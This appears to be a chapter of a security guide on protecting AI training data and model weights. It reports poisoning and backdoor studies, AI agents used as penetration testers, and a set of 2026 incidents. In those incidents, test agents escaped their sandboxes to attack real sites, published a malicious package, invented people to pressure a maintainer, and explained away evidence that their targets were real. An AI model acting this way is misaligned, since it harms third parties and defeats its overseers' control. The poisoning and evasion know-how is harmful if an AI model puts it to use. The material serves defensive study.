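Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that the images can change after the maintainer has looked at them. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different content. The researchers estimated that control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets would have cost $60.

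To protect against tampering, the maintainer can publish a hash of each image, and the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Only two of the ten datasets in the study had hashes, and most of the download scripts for those two didn't check them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets published hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to verify them.

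Strict hash checking discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. A developer that checked hashes would have thrown away 62 per cent of the images it could still download. Hashes also don't reveal whether a page was already poisoned when the maintainer first saved it. For sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back while editors undo vandalism. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

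In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, opponents of AI have released tools that feed faulty or meaningless pages to the programs that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve such pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They were captured between January and June 2026. One page from an earlier capture had reached FineWeb, a filtered dataset ready for training. These findings show that such material gets into training data, but a few hundred documents in an archive of that size are not evidence that any model's behaviour has changed.

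### A seeded test

To find out how well its controls work together, a developer can have authorised staff try to get harmless records into the training data:

1. The testers write records with false but harmless content, such as facts about an invented town. Each contains a unique made-up name that serves as a marker.
2. They pair each one with an ordinary record of similar length and style.
3. They insert both kinds at every entry point without telling the people who run the filters, and keep a private register.
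4. They note which control stops each record, and when.
5. Before training starts, they search the final dataset for the markers and remove any records that remain.

The markers resemble the canaries used to measure leakage, but the testers remove the markers before training. Random strings make poor markers here, because a filter might reject a record because of the string and the testers might wrongly conclude that it had detected the false content. For web data, the testers should edit saved copies of pages instead of posting on other people's sites.

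The results might look like this invented example:

| Entry point | Inserted | Stopped | Control that stopped them | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1,000 | 950 | Filters | Same day |
| Supplier's files, changed in transit | 300 | 300 | Hash check | On delivery |
| Supplier's files, changed before hashing | 300 | 30 | Manual review of a sample | 6 days |
| Answers from a labelling contractor | 300 | 120 | Second reviewer | 2 days |
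| Data store, using an engineer's account | 100 | 0 | None | Never |

The controls stopped 70 per cent of the records overall, but that figure depends on how the testers divided the records between entry points. An attacker who got an engineer's account would face no effective control. The developer could fix this by requiring a second person to approve changes to the data store. A review that takes six days is also too slow if training starts on day three, because the bad records will have begun to change the weights before the review finds them.

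Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They replaced real comments on saved web pages with biased questions and answers, then put the pages through the public tools that produced Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Stage | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
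| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together removed 94.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments that reached them, but they also removed 92.8 per cent of pages with ordinary comments, so they hardly distinguished planted comments from real ones.

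Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with computer code. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code, and judged that 66.5 per cent of the code documents they sampled had defects such as broken logic. A public filtering pipeline for code accepted 93.6 per cent of the service's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks the form of the code, and the faulty code was nearly always well formed. Pipelines for text accepted between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent of the service's text. In another experiment, a small formatting change alone raised the acceptance rate for meaningless pages from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent. The result of a test that uses only one format can therefore depend heavily on which format the tester chooses, and a developer also needs results for the paired ordinary records to know whether a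 filter is detecting anything.

### How many bad records are too many

If an attacker submits 5,000 bad records, a filter that stops 95 per cent of them still lets about 250 through. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

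With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Success in these tests depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data. Developers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

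The behaviour, producing gibberish, was narrow and easy to teach and to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This matters for supplier review because contractors write much of the fine-tuning data, and a contractor who writes 50 answers a day produces 250 in a working week.

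A developer can use these figures to set a target, as long as it doesn't treat 100 documents as a safe limit for every behaviour. To let through no more than 100 bad records, a filter has to stop 98 per cent of 5,000 or 99.8 per cent of 50,000. Capping each source at 2,000 records would achieve as much as the better filter in the first case, if the attacker can't pose as several sources. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filter stops at least 98 per cent of records like the seeded ones, testers need to see it stop 149 seeded records in a row. But some filters are public, so an attacker can test records against them beforehand and submit only those that pass.

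Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Most pages don't have comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. The researchers suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page.

### Signed models and scanners for model files

A signature protects a model only if the system that loads the model checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. A tester can give the loading system five files and see whether it refuses them all:

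- a weight file with one changed byte
- a file with no signature
- a file signed with the wrong key
- an old, withdrawn version with a valid signature
- the correct weights with a changed settings file.

The fourth file will pass unless the system also keeps a list of approved versions. The fifth will pass if the signature covers only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this gap by changing the templates that surround a user's message. Signing and verifying everything in the release prevents these attacks.

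Converting a model creates another gap. People who run open models on their own computers usually use quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save space. These copies are often made by a third party, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover them, and the third party's signature shows only who made them. Checking that a copy is faithful requires repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded enough information for this check, partly because the file format has no place to record the software environment. After working out two missing details for four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A developer that converts its own models can record these details and have a second team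 repeat the conversion.

Model files that can contain code also need a scanner. Some scanners read the file's instructions and compare them with lists of forbidden or permitted functions, while others open the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does. *PickleBall* (2025) showed that attackers can get around lists of forbidden functions because the lists are never complete. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun tested ten scanners in *ShadowPickle* (2026), and the most successful type of malicious file they tried got past the scanners 63 per cent of the time.

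A developer can test its own scanner on a mix of ordinary models and the harmless log-writing files that penetration testers use, and report the true and false positive rates. At least some of the files should come from someone who knows how the scanner works. The tester should also check that the pipeline rejects a file when the scanner crashes or runs out of time. Accepting only formats that cannot contain code is safer, and the tester then confirms that the pipeline rejects all others. Scanners of this kind look only for malicious code, so they cannot find a backdoor in the weights themselves.

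### Looking for backdoors in the finished model

A tester who examines only the finished model usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger or the behaviour it causes. If the trigger is any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

Ordinary evaluations don't help much to detect tampering either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts. Without a trigger, it almost never did. Before the agent training, it averaged 58.5 per cent on tests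 of general ability, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Some backdoored models still ran the command when only 0.0005 per cent of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. The 250 documents in the gibberish study contained a similar amount, 420,000 tokens.

Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models kept more of the hidden behaviour. Later training largely removed a milder effect tested by Graf and colleagues, a preference for one brand over another. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured brand 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model, but training it as an assistant cut the difference to less than three percentage points.

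Specialised tests sometimes find a backdoor even when the tester doesn't know the trigger. In one such test, the model writes freely and may repeat some of the poisoned text. In a trial in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, though comparing the model with a second one made that output stand out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead searched the weights of small models without running them. The method identified part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for it.

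Tests for backdoors also have theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give any type of model a backdoor that is undetectable to testers who can only query it. Early proofs for testers who can also see the weights covered only simple networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to certain deep networks, even against testers with unlimited computing power. These proofs assume the attacker trains the model, so they apply more to a model from an untrusted supplier than to a developer's own model trained on some poisoned data.

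Finding no sign of tampering in a finished model is weaker evidence of protection than a good result from a seeded test, in which testers insert known bad records and count how many get past the controls. The tampering they look for in a finished model may not exist, and failing to find it could mean only that they used the wrong method. Testers can also repeat a seeded test before each training run, when bad records are still easy to remove.

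A seeded test covers only the entry points that the testers thought of. It doesn't check data collected before the current controls existed or a base model from another company. Tests of the finished model can catch some of these cases, and if they find a trigger that works, the finding is conclusive. Developers have good reason to run both kinds of test, and to put more effort into testing the finished model when they didn't control the earlier stages of training.

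The developer can also measure how well its tests detect backdoors by planting some itself. One team trains several small models with harmless backdoors and several without, and another team tries to tell them apart. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for a similar purpose in *AuditBench*. Auditors' success varied greatly with the training method, and was higher for models that had learned the behaviour from documents than for those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. The practice models should therefore include both kinds, because a team that practised only on models trained on documents would overestimate its chance of finding a real backdoor.

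## AI agents as penetration testers

Most of the tests described so far take skilled people days or weeks, and such people are scarce. AI agents can now do part of the work. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, such as finding a way into a network and reporting how it got in.

### How an agent runs a test

Like a human tester, an agent alternates between discovery and attack. The model chooses a step, runs a tool such as a network scanner, and uses the output to choose the next step. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) describes systems in which one model does everything and others in which several agents divide the planning, scanning and checking.

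A developer can have an agent look for routes to its weights by giving it a contractor's account and a marker file as the target, as it would human testers. The rules of engagement go into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow them, so a firewall should also block every address outside the agreed scope. A separate system should log each command and its output where the agent can't edit the record. Someone also has to be able to stop the test at once. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had three ways to do this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*: ending the agent's program, shutting down its computer and cutting the computer's network connection.

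When the agent reports a finding, a person repeats the attack before anyone changes the system. That person should also read the log to see how the agent succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

An agent also brings a risk that human testers mostly don't, because it may follow instructions that an intruder has planted in the systems it attacks. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath warn that someone who manipulates a testing agent could turn it against the wrong targets. Before a test, the developer can put a harmless instruction in a file on the network and see whether the agent obeys it. The developer should also consider where the model runs. If another company hosts it, that company receives details of the network's weaknesses as the agent finds them, including any keys.

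### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents all started with a student's permissions. The researchers compared about ten hours of work from each person with the first ten hours of their own agent system, ARTEMIS, and scored findings by technical difficulty and severity.

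| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | About $60 (typical US rate) |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |

The version with several models beat nine of the ten professionals, and the cheaper version beat five. The software around the model made a large difference. OpenAI's Codex, which also used GPT-5, beat only two professionals, and two other agent systems refused the task.

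Some of the false findings came from misreading a server's reply. ARTEMIS reported logging in with default passwords because the server replied "200 OK", but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious weakness that eight of the professionals found. The professionals gave up on an old server because their browsers would not load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

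The hourly prices leave out the cost of checking the findings. Over ten hours, the cheaper version cost about $180 and produced six valid findings, while the other cost $590 and produced nine. If a person paid $60 an hour needs two hours to check each finding, checking the 11 findings from each version adds $1,320 to its cost. The total cost per valid finding is then about $250 for the cheaper version and $212 for the more expensive one.

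The professionals had less time than in a penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the study didn't measure whether anyone would have caught the agents. The ranking is a rough guide because the study included only ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS. The models are also now more than a year old.

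### What benchmarks and ranges measure

A benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks and scores them the same way each time. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 898 real flaws in software that includes the Linux kernel and the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack that reads a protected secret. A successful attack shows that the flaw can be exploited, which a vulnerability scan does not establish.

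With standard defences turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but a developer can't assume they make a known flaw safe to leave in place.

An agent's failure to exploit a flaw is weaker evidence than a success, because each agent made one attempt per task in the main experiment and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Across all the experiments, including some with a six-hour limit, at least one agent succeeded on 239 tasks, so many flaws that one model or one attempt failed to exploit were exploitable.

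In another 69 tasks for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5, the agent got the secret through a different flaw from the one it had been told to use. These did not count as successes. A company paying for a penetration test would probably be glad to learn about the extra flaws, but the results also show how readily agents use methods their testers did not intend.

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the hardest of these, which has stronger security controls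 and no planted attack path.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network is at least 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12)). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, though an error in the setup gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

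Some tasks are still too hard for AI agents. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber tests, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

A range also differs from a defended company. AISI has noted that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has better controls than the earlier ranges, but no security team was watching during the test. An agent can make thousands of noisy attempts in a range, but in a company one of them might lead a defender to block its account. A developer could use an agent in a red-team exercise to find out whether its own staff would react in time.

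### When testing is cheap and continuous

At $50 a run, testing a network every night would cost about $18,000 a year, compared with $14,400 for two people who each work for three weeks at $60 an hour. A real company's network is larger than a range, so each run would probably cost more, but a developer could still afford to test far more often than once a year. It could also start a run whenever someone changes who can read the weight store.

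More frequent testing also improves coverage. The ten professionals in the university study found 49 different valid weaknesses between them, but none of them found more than 13. One noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS could start a new agent for each promising lead, with up to eight working at once.

Repeated runs of the same model are not independent, however. If a model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, 50 runs may all miss it. Using a second model helps. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. Human testers are still useful, particularly for weaknesses that depend on how staff work or what a web page looks like.

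When a nightly run finds a new route to the weights, either the network or the model may have changed. The developer can tell which by rerunning the old model on the current network. A network that hasn't changed can still become vulnerable when models improve. A company that had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol could have concluded that it was secure against AI agents, but it would not have been secure against the next generation of models. The developer should therefore record which model produced a clean result and repeat the test when a much better model appears.

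Cheap testing can also produce findings faster than people can check them. If an agent submits 11 findings a night and each takes two hours to check, the developer needs about three people checking them full time. An automatic check that repeats each attack in a fresh environment can remove many false findings first. Even valid findings are of little use if nobody has time to fix the flaws.

Attackers can use agents too. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Anyone can download and modify open models, however, and in AISI's tests, recent ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute cautioned that this gap can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, a developer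 has perhaps half a year to find and fix the vulnerabilities that the best models can detect before many more attackers can find them.

This also affects which attackers a test should imitate. RAND defines its lowest security level around an amateur attacker with several days and up to $1,000, and the fastest Zero Energy run took much less time and money. RAND's experts made their ratings in 2024, and an amateur with a capable agent could now be closer to the professional at the next level. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results.

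### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in a hacking test had acted against real systems or people. The testers had reduced or switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test environment had to contain the agents.

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The test environment let the agents install software packages but was otherwise meant to be isolated. To get the answers to the test, the agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research environment and then in the live systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts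 that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. Other companies would benefit from having an open model ready before an attack.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its testing partner Irregular had built the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live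 data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into an application after scanning about 9,000 targets. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, dating from January, according to a later assessment by the company. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts that it had not known to include. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked a real website from an environment at Irregular that had a similar fault.

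AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible within the permitted scope, but agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct.

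### Testing the test environment first

| Where it happened | How agents reached the outside | Check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through previously unknown flaws | A hostile test of the environment, with a second barrier around it |
| Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | One attempt to connect to the internet before the first run |
| AISI | Through a connection the testers allowed | A test of which outside addresses agents could reach, and live monitoring |

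The fault at Irregular would have been the easiest to find. A tester could have run an ordinary program in the environment that tried to contact an outside server. If the server received anything, the environment was not isolated. Running this check in January would have taken much less work than searching 481 million transcripts in the autumn.

Anthropic now asks for such a check before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

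- The environment has no internet access by default, and the keys to the model stay outside it.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- The testers confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, and say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".
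- A monitor watches the run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

Instructions that falsely describe the environment can give a model a reason to dismiss evidence that its target is real, but accurate instructions are not enough. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this claim in its later assessment after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record of the malicious package case to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous.

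Newer models still need to be isolated. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Anthropic models did so about 30 per cent of the time. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Monitors need testing as well. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But one monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Testers should therefore also watch network traffic, which shows connections to real servers regardless of what the model writes.

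AISI is adding live monitoring to its ranges, along with finer controls on internet access, and now requires staff to justify any internet connection. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 as the US federal government's most detailed on securing environments for AI model tests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency led the work.

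A developer that wants an agent to attack the developer's weight store should first check the agent's environment with a simple program that can only try to make connections. If the agent needs some internet access, the testers can list the addresses it may reach and try both permitted and forbidden ones, as they would with an authorisation matrix. They should then test the monitor by having the program break a rule on purpose, and time how long the run takes to stop. They should let the agent in only after these checks, and repeat them whenever anyone changes the environment.

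## From findings to better controls

If a developer's agents test its network every night, they will soon find more flaws than its staff can fix in a week. The staff have to decide which flaws to fix first, find out why each one existed, and confirm that each fix works.

### One finding from report to closure

In this invented example, testers take over a service account that runs a storage dashboard. The dashboard shows how full each storage bucket is, so the account only needs to read file names and sizes. But the testers open a marker file stored next to the weights of an unreleased model, so an intruder could have used the account to copy the weights.

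| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduction | An engineer from outside the test team repeats the attack and reads the marker |
| 0 | Severity | The security team puts the finding at the top of its list, because the account is one step from the weights |
| 0 | Containment | The team removes the account's permission to open files and replaces its key |
| 2 | Root cause | The team finds that the company's "storage viewer" role lets accounts open files as well as list them, and that 11 other accounts have the role |
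| 3 | Owner and deadline | The head of storage takes responsibility for a permanent repair within 30 days |
| 21 | Redesign | The storage team creates a role that can only list files, and moves all 12 accounts to it |
| 24 | Retest | The testers repeat the attack and try variations |
| 25 | Automated check | A program starts trying the attack every night, and the security team closes the finding |

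Containment should include a search of the access logs, because an intruder may have found the account before the testers did. If the account could open files for two years and the logs go back 90 days, a clean search covers only about an eighth of that time. The team should also contain the other 11 accounts as soon as it finds them, without waiting for the redesign.

Containment had already blocked the original attack on day 0, so repeating only that attack on day 24 would prove little. The testers should also try the old key, the other 11 accounts and a new account with default permissions. They should check that the dashboard still works, because if it doesn't, someone will probably restore the account's old permission.

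Retests are particularly important when an AI model writes the patch. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated software flaws. Few of the patches blocked every known attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the root cause in place, and others protected only some of the vulnerable code.

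The nightly program tries to open the marker with every account that should be denied access. It should also try one account that should succeed. If that attempt fails, the program is broken and its other results are unreliable. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Here, the conclusion might hold only while all weights are in one store, so adding a second store would reopen the finding.

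### Why severity scores can mislead

Many organisations rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much it affects the secrecy, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system, but not on what the system contains. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only base scores, so each organisation has to adjust them for its own systems.

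The table applies the CVSS version 3.1 formula to the dashboard account and to an invented flaw in a server that hosts the staff lunch menu. The adjusted scores reflect the high importance of confidentiality for the model weights, and the low importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability for the menu.

| Flaw | Base score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard account can read the weights | 6.5 (medium) | 8.3 (high) |
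| An outsider can take over the menu server without logging in | 9.8 (critical) | 8.0 (high) |

A team that used base scores would repair the menu server first. Even the adjusted scores are nearly equal, although one flaw exposes the company's most valuable asset and the other exposes only a menu.

Other scoring systems don't solve the problem. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement. Flaws that attackers later exploited did tend to have higher CVSS scores, so CVSS is useful for deciding which published flaws to patch. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited, fewer than 20 per cent ever had an EPSS estimate above 50 per cent before they were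 listed. EPSS also covers only published flaws, so it gives no score to a mistake in a company's own permissions.

### Ranking by attack path

When a flaw could help an attacker reach the model weights, it is better to rank whole attack paths than individual flaws. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines the difficulty of all the steps on a path and counts the harm once, at the goal. A flaw that does little damage by itself can then rank highly because it is a step toward the weights.

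The assessor's map of accounts that can reach the weights already shows many of these paths. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces such maps to a 2009 paper by Dunagan and colleagues on the "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder uses each account they take over to reach others. The testers' findings add steps that permission records don't show.

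Suppose the map contains four paths to the weights:

1. menu server → dashboard account → weights
2. key in a shared notebook → dashboard account → weights
3. careless help desk → dashboard account → weights
4. key in a shared notebook → backup server → weights

Repairing the menu server, which has the highest base score, removes one path. Repairing the dashboard account removes three, and deleting the notebook key as well removes the fourth. The developer could then repair the backup server and the help desk, which might be part of paths that nobody has found yet.

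*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) applied a similar method to the findings of an AI testing agent. Switching off an old protocol for looking up computer names was an easy way to close one attack path, but it left parallel ones open. Tightening the rules for issuing login certificates blocked more of them. The map also showed that one finding, which looked minor by itself, was two steps from one of the most valuable assets.

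Counting paths ignores how difficult each one is, and one path that takes ten minutes can be more dangerous than three that take months. The team should therefore estimate the time and skill each path requires, and block an easy path first even if it shares no steps with the others.

### Accepting a risk

Some flaws would cost more to repair than the harm they could cause, and others have to wait for a supplier to fix them. Formal risk acceptance is a signed decision to leave such a flaw in place. The signed document should describe the attack path, explain why the organisation isn't repairing the flaw, list any temporary protection and give an expiry date. If the dashboard came from a supplier and could not run without permission to open files, the developer might accept the risk for 60 days and, during that time, restrict the account to one server and set an alarm for any attempt to open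 a weight file.

A manager responsible for a product launch can abuse this process by accepting a risk to the weights because a delay would hurt them and a theft would hurt others. The person who signs off on a risk should be the one who would answer for the theft. Chip makers are in a similar position when they declare physical attacks on encrypted memory out of scope, since their customers bear much of the risk.

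A manager can also keep renewing an acceptance. Each one looks temporary, but six 60-day acceptances in a row leave the flaw open for almost a year, so someone more senior should have to approve each renewal. Accepted risks can combine, too. One manager might accept the risk from the notebook key because it opens only the dashboard account, while another accepts the risk from the dashboard account because outsiders have no key to it. Together they have accepted an open path to the weights, so the security team should check each new acceptance against the map of attack paths.

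An honest decision can still rest on a bad estimate of risk. In November 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described a red-team exercise at an American infrastructure organisation whose leaders had given low priority to a flaw their own security staff had found. The leaders had misjudged both the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

### Estimating what the testers missed

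Two teams that test the same system independently can estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 are half of the total:

*total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30*

If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The teams know of 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. With numbers this small, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from the known 25 to about 36.

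The estimate assumes that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. In practice, some flaws are easy for anyone to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Flaws that neither team can find don't affect the calculation. If the system had another 20 flaws that only a specialist in training clusters would recognise, the true total would be 50, but the estimate would still be 30.

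The problem is clearer with two runs of the same AI agent. If each run finds 20 flaws and 19 are the same, the estimate is 21 flaws in total, but the overlap is large mostly because the runs are alike. When teams have similar training and tools, the estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. Teams with different specialities can have a small overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

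Using different testers also makes it more likely that someone will find the remaining flaws. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, which covers the British scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms, strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between exercises. Regulators ask firms that don't to explain why.

### How many findings get repaired

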